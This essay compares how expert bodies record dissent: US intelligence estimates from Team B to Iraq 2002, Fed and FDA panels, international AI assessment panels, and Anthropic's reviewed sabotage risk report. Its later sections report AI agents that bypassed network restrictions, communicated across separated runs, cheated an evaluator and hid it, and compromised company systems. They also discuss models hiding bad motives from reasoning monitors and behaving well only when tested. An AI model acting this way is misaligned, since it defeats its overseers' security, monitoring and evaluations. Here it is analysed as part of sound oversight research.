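By the mid-1970s a group of outside advisers to the president believed that the annual estimates understated Soviet strength. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let three panels of outsiders use the agencies' secret data to write competing assessments. The panels, which became known as Team B, covered the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, and Soviet strategic aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known panel, on strategic aims.

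Pipes's panel accused the CIA's analysts of assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel thought Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. The criticism had some merit, because analysts should ask what the other side believes, and Soviet military writers did discuss fighting a nuclear war.

The panel's forecasts were much worse. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235, as Anne Hessing Cahn reported in *Team B* (1993). The panel also found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might already have deployed one without anyone noticing. If missing evidence is treated as a sign of concealment, failing to find a weapon cannot lower the estimate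 of the threat.

Team B was not the only source of exaggeration, since a 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' regular estimates had overstated the pace of Soviet modernisation from 1974 to 1986, a period that began before the exercise. But the organisers had made the outcome predictable by filling Pipes's panel with people who already thought the estimates too mild, which a Senate committee criticised in 1978. The organisers could have asked a second panel to argue that the estimates were too alarming, and readers would have learned more from comparing the two reports than from either alone.

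### Iraq, 2002: three dissents

In September 2002, with Congress about to vote on using force against Iraq, several senators asked for an estimate of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The officer in charge circulated a draft on September 23, held a single all-day meeting on September 25, and had the agency heads' approval on October 1. Nobody sent the text to outside experts. Three parts of the government recorded different views in the estimate, yet the council's vice chairman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held different views.

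The most important dispute concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs. Analysts at the Energy Department, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else. One analyst thought a plan to use them in centrifuges was so hopeless that the United States "should just give them the tubes". Their walls were three times as thick as those of the metal rotors in known high-speed centrifuges, and Iraq would have needed at least 12,000 working machines to make enough uranium for one bomb a year.

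The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy and thought the tubes were most likely for artillery rockets. An army intelligence centre had argued that 60,000 tubes, the number Iraq wanted, were too few for a rocket force. But its analyst did not know that Iraq had bought 160,000 tubes for the same rocket in 1989 and still had 66,000 of them in 1996. This was a hidden profile like those in the group experiments, since the useful fact was in the government's files but had not reached the analyst who needed it.

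The National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) show where each dissent appeared in the summary at the front of the estimate. The last column shows what remained of each dissent in the unclassified paper that the CIA published a few days later.

| Dissenter | Disputed claim | Place in the classified summary | In the public paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | The tubes were for centrifuges | One sentence in parentheses | "Some" specialists disagreed |
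| State Department | Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme | A box at the end | Only the word "most" |
| Air Force | Iraq's new drone was probably meant to spread germ weapons | A separate note with a reason | Only the word "most" |

Even in the classified text, "most agencies" hid a close vote on the tubes. The four agencies that analysed every kind of evidence split evenly, with the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency on one side and Energy and State on the other. The majority came from counting two more agencies, one that intercepted communications and one that interpreted images.

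On whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, the same four split three to one, because Energy accepted the conclusion while rejecting the main evidence for it. According to the Arms Control Association, an Energy analyst later explained that the department had not wanted to oppose the prevailing view before the war. Accepting the conclusion greatly weakened Energy's objection, because administration officials could then point out, as they did in the New York Times report *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, that even Energy believed Iraq had revived the programme.

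### What the public read

Most citizens had to rely on the public paper, a week before Congress was due to vote. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares it with the classified text. Editors had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings. For example, "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents" became a flat statement that Iraq had them.

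The official responsible said he had avoided "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know which agency would appear as the author. But Kent had hoped that readers would take "we judge" to mean "probably", or about a 75 percent chance, so deleting the phrase made a probable judgment read as a fact.

The editors also cut a box from the classified version that listed the agencies' confidence levels, including their low confidence in their ability to assess whether Saddam Hussein would share chemical or biological weapons with al-Qaeda. The editors added a phrase about possible biological attacks on the United States to a finding that had not mentioned them. Other edits made Iraq look less dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the editors dropped a claim that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered germ weapons, as well as an upper estimate of 500 tons of chemical agents.

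Officials defended leaving out the names of the dissenting agencies by arguing that if Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know this cover story was plausible. But the paper already stated that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, so Iraq could learn this anyway. Without the names, readers could not tell that these specialists included the government's own nuclear experts. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that both sets of dissenters it examined, on the tubes and on the drone, were widely regarded as the leading experts on the question.

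### What the inquiries found

After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, no stockpiles of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical ones. They concluded that the tubes were best explained by rocket production. In 2005 the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, described the estimate's main assessments as "all wrong". Only the finding that some Iraqi missiles exceeded the permitted range proved correct.

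The dissenters were therefore right about the nuclear programme and the tubes, though State had allowed that Iraq might be pursuing a full programme and had written that the evidence was inadequate to show it. The Senate Intelligence Committee also judged that the Air Force's note on the drone reflected the evidence better than the majority view.

No agency dissented on whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so the right to dissent in a footnote could not help. Nearly all the information about mobile germ-weapon laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Adding agencies does not help when they all share a bad source, which is the problem Dietrich and List described.

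The Senate committee blamed "group think", the pressure to conform to a group's perceived consensus. Analysts expected to find weapons programmes and read ambiguous purchases as proof of them. The agencies had formal ways to challenge such assumptions, including devil's advocates and "red teams" that argue the opposing case, but used none. The CIA did hire contractors to study the tubes, but it gave them only its own information, and they answered in a day.

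The WMD Commission described reasoning much like Team B's. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts treated this as a cover story, so they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support for the theory. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but the commission added that they worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism.

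### The reforms

Congress responded in 2004 with a law that created a Director of National Intelligence and required the director to ensure that agencies carried out alternative analysis. In 2007 the director's office issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysts, and revised it in 2015. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty, consider alternatives, and say when a judgment has changed.

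The revised directive also did much of what Kent had wanted by assigning terms to seven ranges of probability. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" 55 to 80, and "very likely" 80 to 95. Analysts may not state a probability and their confidence in the evidence in the same sentence, because readers tend to mix the two up. No range includes both 20 and 80 percent, so Kent's board could not have agreed on any of the seven terms for Yugoslavia, and its members would have had to discover their disagreement before they approved the sentence.

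Later public summaries have been more open about disagreement. In August 2021 the director's office reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal as the origin of COVID-19, with low confidence. One agency leaned towards a laboratory accident, with moderate confidence, and three could not decide. The summary did not name the agencies, but it gave the number holding each view and their confidence, which the Iraq paper's phrase "most analysts" had concealed.

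The directive improves the text more than it changes minds, because an analyst can satisfy a requirement to consider alternatives with one paragraph that nobody believes.

### Can an organisation appoint its dissenters?

Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate is less useful to a group than a genuine dissenter. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing someone who held a minority view with groups containing someone who only played that role. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the other members did not know the person's real opinion, knew that it matched the role, or knew that it did not. The genuine dissenter prompted more and better ideas for solving the group's problem than the devil's advocate did in any of the three.

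In a related experiment from the same year, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Members may treat the advocate's points as part of a game, answer them, and feel that they have tested their view.

The researchers studied small laboratory groups and measured the ideas people produced, not the accuracy of forecasts. The findings still suggest that an organiser should look for people who already disagree before assigning anyone to argue against the group. In 2002 the agencies did not need to appoint a sceptic about the tubes, because Energy had been explaining its objections since 2001. Sincere dissenters can still be wrong, as Team B's members were when they made forecasts that were far too high.

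### Does publicity silence people?

The US Federal Reserve accidentally tested whether publishing everything a group says protects dissent. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates, and for years its staff taped the meetings and kept transcripts that most members did not know about. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them after a five-year delay.

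Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the transcripts to record when members voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Members became less likely to do so after 1993. The committee's formal votes were public both before and after, so the change probably came from members knowing that outsiders would read their discussion.

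Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found a benefit. They used software to identify the topics in each speech and compared new members, who still had reputations to build, with experienced ones. After 1993 the new members came better prepared and brought more data to the discussion of the economy, but in the debate on interest rates they engaged less with their colleagues and kept closer to the chairman's themes. The better preparation seemed to outweigh the extra conformity, based on a measure of how far each member's topics spread to others.

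Both studies found that publicity made open debate more cautious, and the later one found that it also made people work harder. For a risk panel, this favours publishing each member's final estimate and reasons but not a record of the discussion. Members can then raise a half-formed doubt without having to defend it in print.

### Who votes first

The order of voting can also hide dissent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2007 the FDA began moving to simultaneous votes, after which members explain their choices.

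In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord studied the committees' votes. Two members may vote alike because they read the same evidence or because the second copies the first, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate these causes. They found that when members voted one after another, some followed earlier voters against their own assessment.

Suppose eleven experts vote yes or no in turn, and each privately has a 70 percent chance of being right. If the first two vote yes, a third who leans towards no sees two opinions against their own and may sensibly join the majority. Everyone after that faces the same choice and also votes yes. The table shows how large this effect can be if all members reason this way and follow their own view when opinions, including their own, are evenly split.

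| Eleven experts, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right | Vote is unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| They vote at the same time | 92% | 2% |
| They vote in turn | 84% | 58% |

Voting in turn makes the panel less accurate and far more often unanimous, so the decision-maker gets a worse answer that looks more certain. Real experts are more stubborn than the ones in this example, and they usually discuss the evidence before they vote. But a simultaneous vote takes no extra effort, and it records each member's view before anyone can adjust it.

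### Which dissents counted

The State Department's doubts about African uranium show that a dissent's position in the text matters. The Iraq estimate stated on page 24 that Iraq had been "vigorously trying to procure uranium ore". State's view that claims of Iraqi attempts to get uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared on page 84, at the end of a passage with a heading about aluminium tubes. The officer in charge had kept the uranium claim out of the summary because the agencies did not consider it essential, so State's objection was left out too.

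President George W. Bush cited a British version of the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003. That July, a White House official told reporters that Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, did not read footnotes in a 90-page document. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that, according to congressional aides, no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. Some later intelligence papers left out State's dissent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. When the CIA released the estimate in June 2004, only 14 of its 93 pages had any text, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that had requested it.

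Placing the dissent prominently was still not enough. The National Journal (2006) reported that in early October 2002 Bush received a one-page summary of the estimate, which included the view of Energy and State that the tubes were for conventional weapons. But officials said they had relied on repeated assurances from the CIA's director, George Tenet, that the tubes were for centrifuges. A president who is told only that two departments disagree has to choose whom to trust, and Bush saw Tenet six mornings a week.

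The dissenters' reasons were more useful than their votes because other people could check the reasons. If the tubes were for rockets, a rocket factory should have been using them. When international inspectors returned to Iraq, they found one, with 13,000 finished rockets and many older tubes that had corroded outdoors. The corrosion explained why Iraq wanted replacements with a protective coating. The inspectors reported before the war that the evidence was completely consistent with rockets. The CIA rejected the finding and sent most of its replies only to senior policymakers.

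In 1962 the photographs settled the argument between McCone and the estimators within days, because both sides accepted what the pictures showed. In 2003 nobody had agreed in advance what evidence would change the majority's mind, and nobody had to reopen the estimate when contrary evidence arrived. Feynman could threaten to withhold his signature, and the JNC 8 minority could publish its own paper, but the analysts at Energy and State had only their footnotes in a secret document that was already finished.

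## How international panels on AI handle disagreement

Two international bodies write scientific assessments of AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and published its first report in July 2026, with Bengio as one of two co-chairs. The Safety Report works as a chaired panel and the UN panel as a committee, so they handle dissenting members differently.

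### A chair with the final say

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition of the Safety Report. The chair makes the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate, comments on drafts. The procedures handle disagreement in three steps:

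1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the advisory panel to a consensus.
2. If they fail, the chair decides.
3. The panel sees a near-final draft, and members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The Safety Report handles disagreement much as US intelligence estimates did, where agency heads could not outvote the director but could add a footnote. Unlike those estimates, the Safety Report is public, so anyone can read the objection.

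Only members of the advisory panel, such as a government's nominee, can publish an objection. The writing group and the senior advisers share credit for the report but have no similar option under the procedures. A writer who thinks the chair has understated a risk can only try to persuade the chair or leave.

### The two notes of May 2024

The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) has a page titled "Differing views" with two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In the first, he objected that the general tone was "excessively negative" and might lead readers to conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. In the second, he asked that later editions assess the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and cover human rights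 assessments carried out before developers build and deploy a system. He considered the lack of such material a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a specific finding. Yet the contributors wrote in their conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and that experts did not agree on how likely the worst outcomes were, such as humanity losing control of AI. Only one of the members nominated by thirty countries, the EU and the UN recorded a view.

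The other members may have added no notes because the main text already described the disputes. They also had little time. Each note appears beside a country's name, so some may have been reluctant to add one, just as IPCC delegates usually prefer not to see their country in a footnote. The page shows that one member objected to the tone and scope, but it is poor evidence that the rest agreed on the risks.

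The main text handles disputes by setting out the arguments on each side, but it doesn't report how many experts hold each view. Its discussion of fairness, for example, explains that some definitions may conflict, but that other researchers think developers can satisfy several at once in practice. It concludes that making a system fair by every measure remains difficult.

Bengio also signed a chair's note about the report's weaknesses. He wanted the next edition to be more explicit about how convincing individual studies were. He explained that the team had excluded companies from contributing to avoid conflicts of interest, but now wanted evidence from them and from civil society.

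### Later editions

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) was published in January 2025, with an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The UK government (2025) stated that the work followed the agreed procedures, which included the option to note a differing view.

This edition also presented opposing expert views. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *final report of the ipcc of ai*, a law firm's summary, some experts doubted that language models could reason abstractly, while others pointed to models that had solved mathematics problems whose solutions were not in their training data. When OpenAI's new o3 model threatened to make that debate outdated, Bengio added an update note. A chair can add such a note quickly because it doesn't require reopening negotiations over the rest of the text.

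The writers also began publishing shorter updates between editions. The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered new capabilities, and a November update by Bengio and colleagues covered safeguards.

By the second full edition, in February 2026, the advisory panel's role looked narrower. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say the panel gave "technical feedback only", which the writers incorporated "where appropriate". The writing team, led by the chair, jointly had full discretion over the content. The table of contents lists no page of differing views, and the account of the review process does not mention the option of including one, which the 2024 procedures had promised only for the first two publications.

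A disclaimer adds that the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, or of any other contributor, although the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. That weakens one of the main advantages of a chaired panel, which is that critics can ask one person to explain its judgments. Bengio may have to defend a sentence he doesn't believe, whereas Carlsmith could be asked why he believed his own figures.

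The 2026 edition is so open about uncertainty that it is sometimes vague. Bengio and colleagues write that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. These possibilities cover almost every outcome, and the summary does not give their likelihoods. In a foreword, Bengio explains that the team used research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. The climate panel similarly drew on an outside elicitation in 2021 to describe extreme sea-level rise.

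The topics and reviewers also changed between editions. The 2026 writers concentrated on risks from the most advanced AI and left wider effects, including those on human rights, to bodies such as the UN panel. Much of what Seoighe had asked for therefore moved to another forum. Reviewers now included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whereas the interim edition had excluded companies. The United States, where most of these companies are based, is not on the list of countries that nominated advisers, so its government had no nominee to record a differing view.

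### Forty members and a "broad consensus"

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 and appointed the members the following February from a list recommended by the Secretary-General. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests. They do not submit their findings for UN review or approval, so governments cannot delete sentences as they can from an IPCC summary.

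Keeping the panel independent of governments left it without agreed rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance, while developed countries opposed any channel for government influence. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel's rules of procedure would be decided. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides its rules of procedure. The UN's FAQ covers the AI panel's membership and mandate, but not how members vote or what happens to a minority view.

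The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on March 3, 2026, and published its preliminary report on July 1. Its mandate was to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In the report's disclaimer, the panel (2026) describes the content as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous".

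Readers cannot tell whether 39 members or 27 accepted a given finding, or which findings were disputed. The main warning, that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", is as vague as the "serious possibility" in the 1951 Yugoslavia estimate, so members who put the chance at 1 percent and members who put it at 40 percent could both approve it.

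The co-chairs were blunter when speaking for themselves than the panel was in its agreed summary. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as warning that on the present trajectory humanity will fail to realise the gains AI promises. The summary says more mildly that the gains are not automatic and require good governance. Bengio's statement that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm is closer to the panel's text. The contrast is weak evidence that the panel diluted its members' views, because two co-chairs' remarks to the press do not show what the 40 members privately believed.

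### The charge of smoothing

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued, a week after the panel's report came out, that the panel had presented a "smoothed" consensus. They expected forty experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and thought the point of having such a panel was to make that disagreement visible. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

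The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, complained that the report was diluted, calling it a "citation collage" without conviction. It blamed the mandate to be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

The panel's mandate was to document disagreement as well as consensus, and a general disclaimer does not document disagreement. The panel's defenders could reply that members may have had little disagreement to play down, because broad findings are easy to agree on. Nobody outside the panel can check this without knowing what members thought before they started drafting.

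Tucker and colleagues proposed that the panel publish how it reaches conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also asked it to set out competing scientific views and use calibrated terms for uncertainty. These changes would take little effort. Their proposal to publish records of the deliberations is riskier, since making deliberations public made the US Federal Reserve's rate-setters less willing to voice disagreement.

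The panel's membership and funding also drew criticism. Four of the 40 members have their main job at large US technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tucker and colleagues noted that the report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits the amounts, any conditions and members' declarations of interests, though they stressed that this was not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. If interests are disclosed only to the UN, readers can't judge whether a finding reflects the evidence or the choice of members.

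### A faster brief on a real incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may also write shorter briefs between its annual reports. It published the first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on September 21, 2026, about two months after the events it covered. The brief examines what AI agents did between May and July during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. No person directed the agents' individual steps. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and parts of those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

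The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to keep earlier versions available alongside any update. Readers can therefore see if later editing softens a sentence, but they can't see what members cut before the first version.

The brief does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or how soon it might happen. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), offers two interpretations of the incident. The "default interpretation" is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are lagging behind capabilities. The more serious possibility is that agents acquire their own goals from the way developers now train them, then deliberately break safety rules and hide it. The panel does not report how many members favoured each interpretation.

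The two explanations call for different remedies. If the main fault was poor security, OpenAI could fix much of it by building better barriers and monitoring them. If training produced the unwanted goals, more capable agents might plan around those barriers. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, favoured the first explanation. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, since OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules. They wanted the panel to put more weight on the company's liability.

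The dispute is partly about the agents' written reasoning. Tucker and colleagues regard it as plausible text that reveals nothing about intentions, and object to the panel's claim that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit other agents. The panel had explained that it used words such as "goal" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour. By that definition, cheating the evaluator and hiding it are still worrying whatever the agents' text meant, but "willingly" describes more than observable behaviour.

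The brief says some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation "plausible" while others dismiss these outcomes as "highly unlikely". Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent could accept both descriptions. The brief adds, fairly, that no reliable estimate is available, but the panel could have shown how far apart the experts are, as the MIT Delphi study did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the two groups' final estimates were 20 and 0.12 percent. Both may be wrong, but a minister would learn much more from them than from "plausible" and "highly unlikely".

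The wording also describes divisions among experts in general, so readers can't tell whether the 40 panel members who wrote the brief are divided in the same way. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the panel's "structural opacity" among their complaints.

### Two reports, one circle of experts

Agreement between the Safety Report and the UN panel is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, are members of the UN panel, as is Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the 2025 Safety Report. The UN report cites the 2026 Safety Report, and both describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", meaning that proof of a danger may arrive too late to act on.

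Overlap in membership brings in people who know the subject, and some of it is unavoidable in a small field. But if the errors of two equally good assessments correlate at 0.5, together they give about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. A government that wants a second opinion would learn more from a group with different members.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to help with enforcement. The panel can send the EU's AI Office a formal alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, so disagreements within the panel could affect a specific company.

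Under the European Union's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025), the panel adopts its rules by a simple majority, on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The rules must cover voting, and the panel must review them at least every two years. Article 8 does not require the panel to record minority views, but the panel could add a rule that does.

The article also provides for voting by "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time on routine matters, but for a risk judgment it has the opposite effect to the simultaneous votes that the US Food and Drug Administration introduced, because members who are unsure or never opened the email count as agreeing, and anyone with doubts has to be the one to speak up.

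### Votes, conferences and separate tracks

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a design for the UN panel before it existed, in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. In the version they submitted to the UN, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an advisory council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve the report, and each change to its wording, by a two-thirds majority. The proposal allows for notes of dissenting opinions.

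Suppose 13 of 40 panel members think a draft understates a risk and the other 27 are satisfied with it. The table compares the outcomes under each procedure, with the Oxford researchers' two-thirds rule applied to the panel itself.

| Procedure | Does the draft stand? | What readers learn about the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, 2024 procedures | If the chair supports it | Up to 13 notes explaining their views |
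| Safety Report, 2026 edition | If the writing team and chair support it | Whatever the writers decide to include |
| UN panel | Unclear, since "broad consensus" has no stated threshold | Only that members need not endorse every point |
| Two-thirds vote with noted dissents | Yes, with 67.5 percent | Their dissenting opinions |
| EU scientific panel | Depends on the rules the panel adopts | Depends on the rules the panel adopts |

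A two-thirds rule prevents a few governments from deleting a finding, as they did in Berlin, but it doesn't stop a large bloc from doing so. The developing countries' negotiating group at the UN has 134 members, or 69 percent of the 193 countries in the General Assembly. If seats on the council followed the same proportions, that group could rewrite any sentence without outside votes.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, called the Safety Report, to which he has contributed, the best synthesis of evidence available. But he argued that it identifies existing consensus and that no institution helps researchers reach consensus. He proposed that the NeurIPS machine learning conference do this through extended discussion instead of voting, with standard terms for any remaining uncertainty. NeurIPS brings thousands of researchers together, but it depends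 heavily on money from AI companies, a problem Bommasani thinks it can manage, and its reviewing committees have disagreed widely about the same papers.

A proposal from the Carnegie Endowment would have researchers assess the evidence in one forum and governments negotiate over it in another. The UN has adopted a similar arrangement, in which its panel writes the assessments and governments discuss them at a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Separating assessment from negotiation protects the text from political deletions, but it also means that no government has accepted the findings word by word. Defenders of the IPCC's approval process value that acceptance most. Scientists on the panel may also disagree with one another, so they still need their own rules for recording disagreement. The panel's next annual report will go to the second Global Dialogue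 in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

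## How AI companies' risk reports are written and reviewed

International panels assess AI in general, but a company deciding what to do with a particular model relies on assessments by its own staff. Anthropic has published several of these risk reports along with reviews of them, so readers can see the reports' conclusions, the objections from the authors' colleagues and from outsiders, and how the text changed.

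### A pilot report on sabotage

On October 28, 2025, Anthropic released a trial report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model might tamper with safety research, for example, or skew the advice it gives a government. The report dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. Samuel Bowman, Misha Wagner, Fabien Roger and Holden Karnofsky signed it. The team wrote it as practice, because Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which company policy would require such a report.

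Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took about six months. The team spent most of the last several months gathering information, which meant talking to hundreds of people. The team asked who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond.

The team had hoped to make three largely independent arguments: that the model could not carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of trying, and that staff would catch it if it tried. Bowman explained that none was sufficient on its own. Instead, the team defended a few dozen smaller claims and used them to assess nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe.

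That change limits how much confidence readers can have in the result. Suppose each of the three arguments has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. If any one of them is enough to show that the model is safe, the case fails only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.1 percent of the time. If the case needs all three, it fails 27 percent of the time. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged in the report that its capability findings, alignment findings and safeguards were all "load-bearing", and that a substantial change in any one could greatly increase the risk. If an argument failed, the company would have to assess the model again, though a catastrophe would not necessarily follow.

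The team concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability, explaining that nobody understood the nine routes well enough for the team to agree on a precise estimate. That is a good reason not to publish a single number, but the four authors could have published their individual estimates or a range. As with "a serious possibility" in 1951, readers cannot tell whether the authors all meant the same thing by "very low".

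A number would also have needed a limit to compare it with. In July 2026 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, still urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing team had access to the same information as the authors. Its reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. According to Bowman, they disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

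METR, the outside evaluator, began its official review on August 20, 2025, under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and other unpublished material. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent. METR also interviewed one employee who had not seen Anthropic's answers, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

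Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and staff check it for signs of bad intentions. If training discourages a model from revealing such intentions, innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that it has none. Because of a misunderstanding among its staff, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

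METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each objection as minor, significant or critical, where "critical" means that it would probably change the main conclusion. An earlier draft contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections. The published version has 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with many of the others. The significant objections were:

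- The model might have bad motives that never appear in its written reasoning.
- The model might recognise when it is being tested, so its good behaviour in tests proves less than Anthropic claimed.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

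An outside commentator who summarised the report was not surprised by its conclusion either, but questioned how the team had reached it. The team had rated each factor that reduced a risk as weak, moderate or strong, then weighed the factors informally. The commentator thought this method left a lot of room for disagreement and would inspire little confidence if a model might be manipulating the results.

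| Reader | What they could see | View of the conclusion | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report team | Everything | Risk is "very low" but not negligible | Leaks of company secrets were the route they could least rule out |
| Stress-testing team | Everything | Agreed | Some of the framing and evidence |
| METR | The unredacted report and the company's answers | Agreed | Good behaviour and innocent-looking reasoning proved less than claimed |
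| Outside commentator | The public text | Not surprised | The informal weighing of evidence |

These four readers all relied mainly on Anthropic's evidence, so their opinions are not independent of one another. METR had its own earlier measurements of what Claude models can do, but it could not check some of the company's figures, such as how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor.

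### Publishing before everyone agreed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that they did not endorse every concern the reviewers raised. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements. But they considered the subject too timely to keep "delaying to await consensus", and released the report with both reviews.

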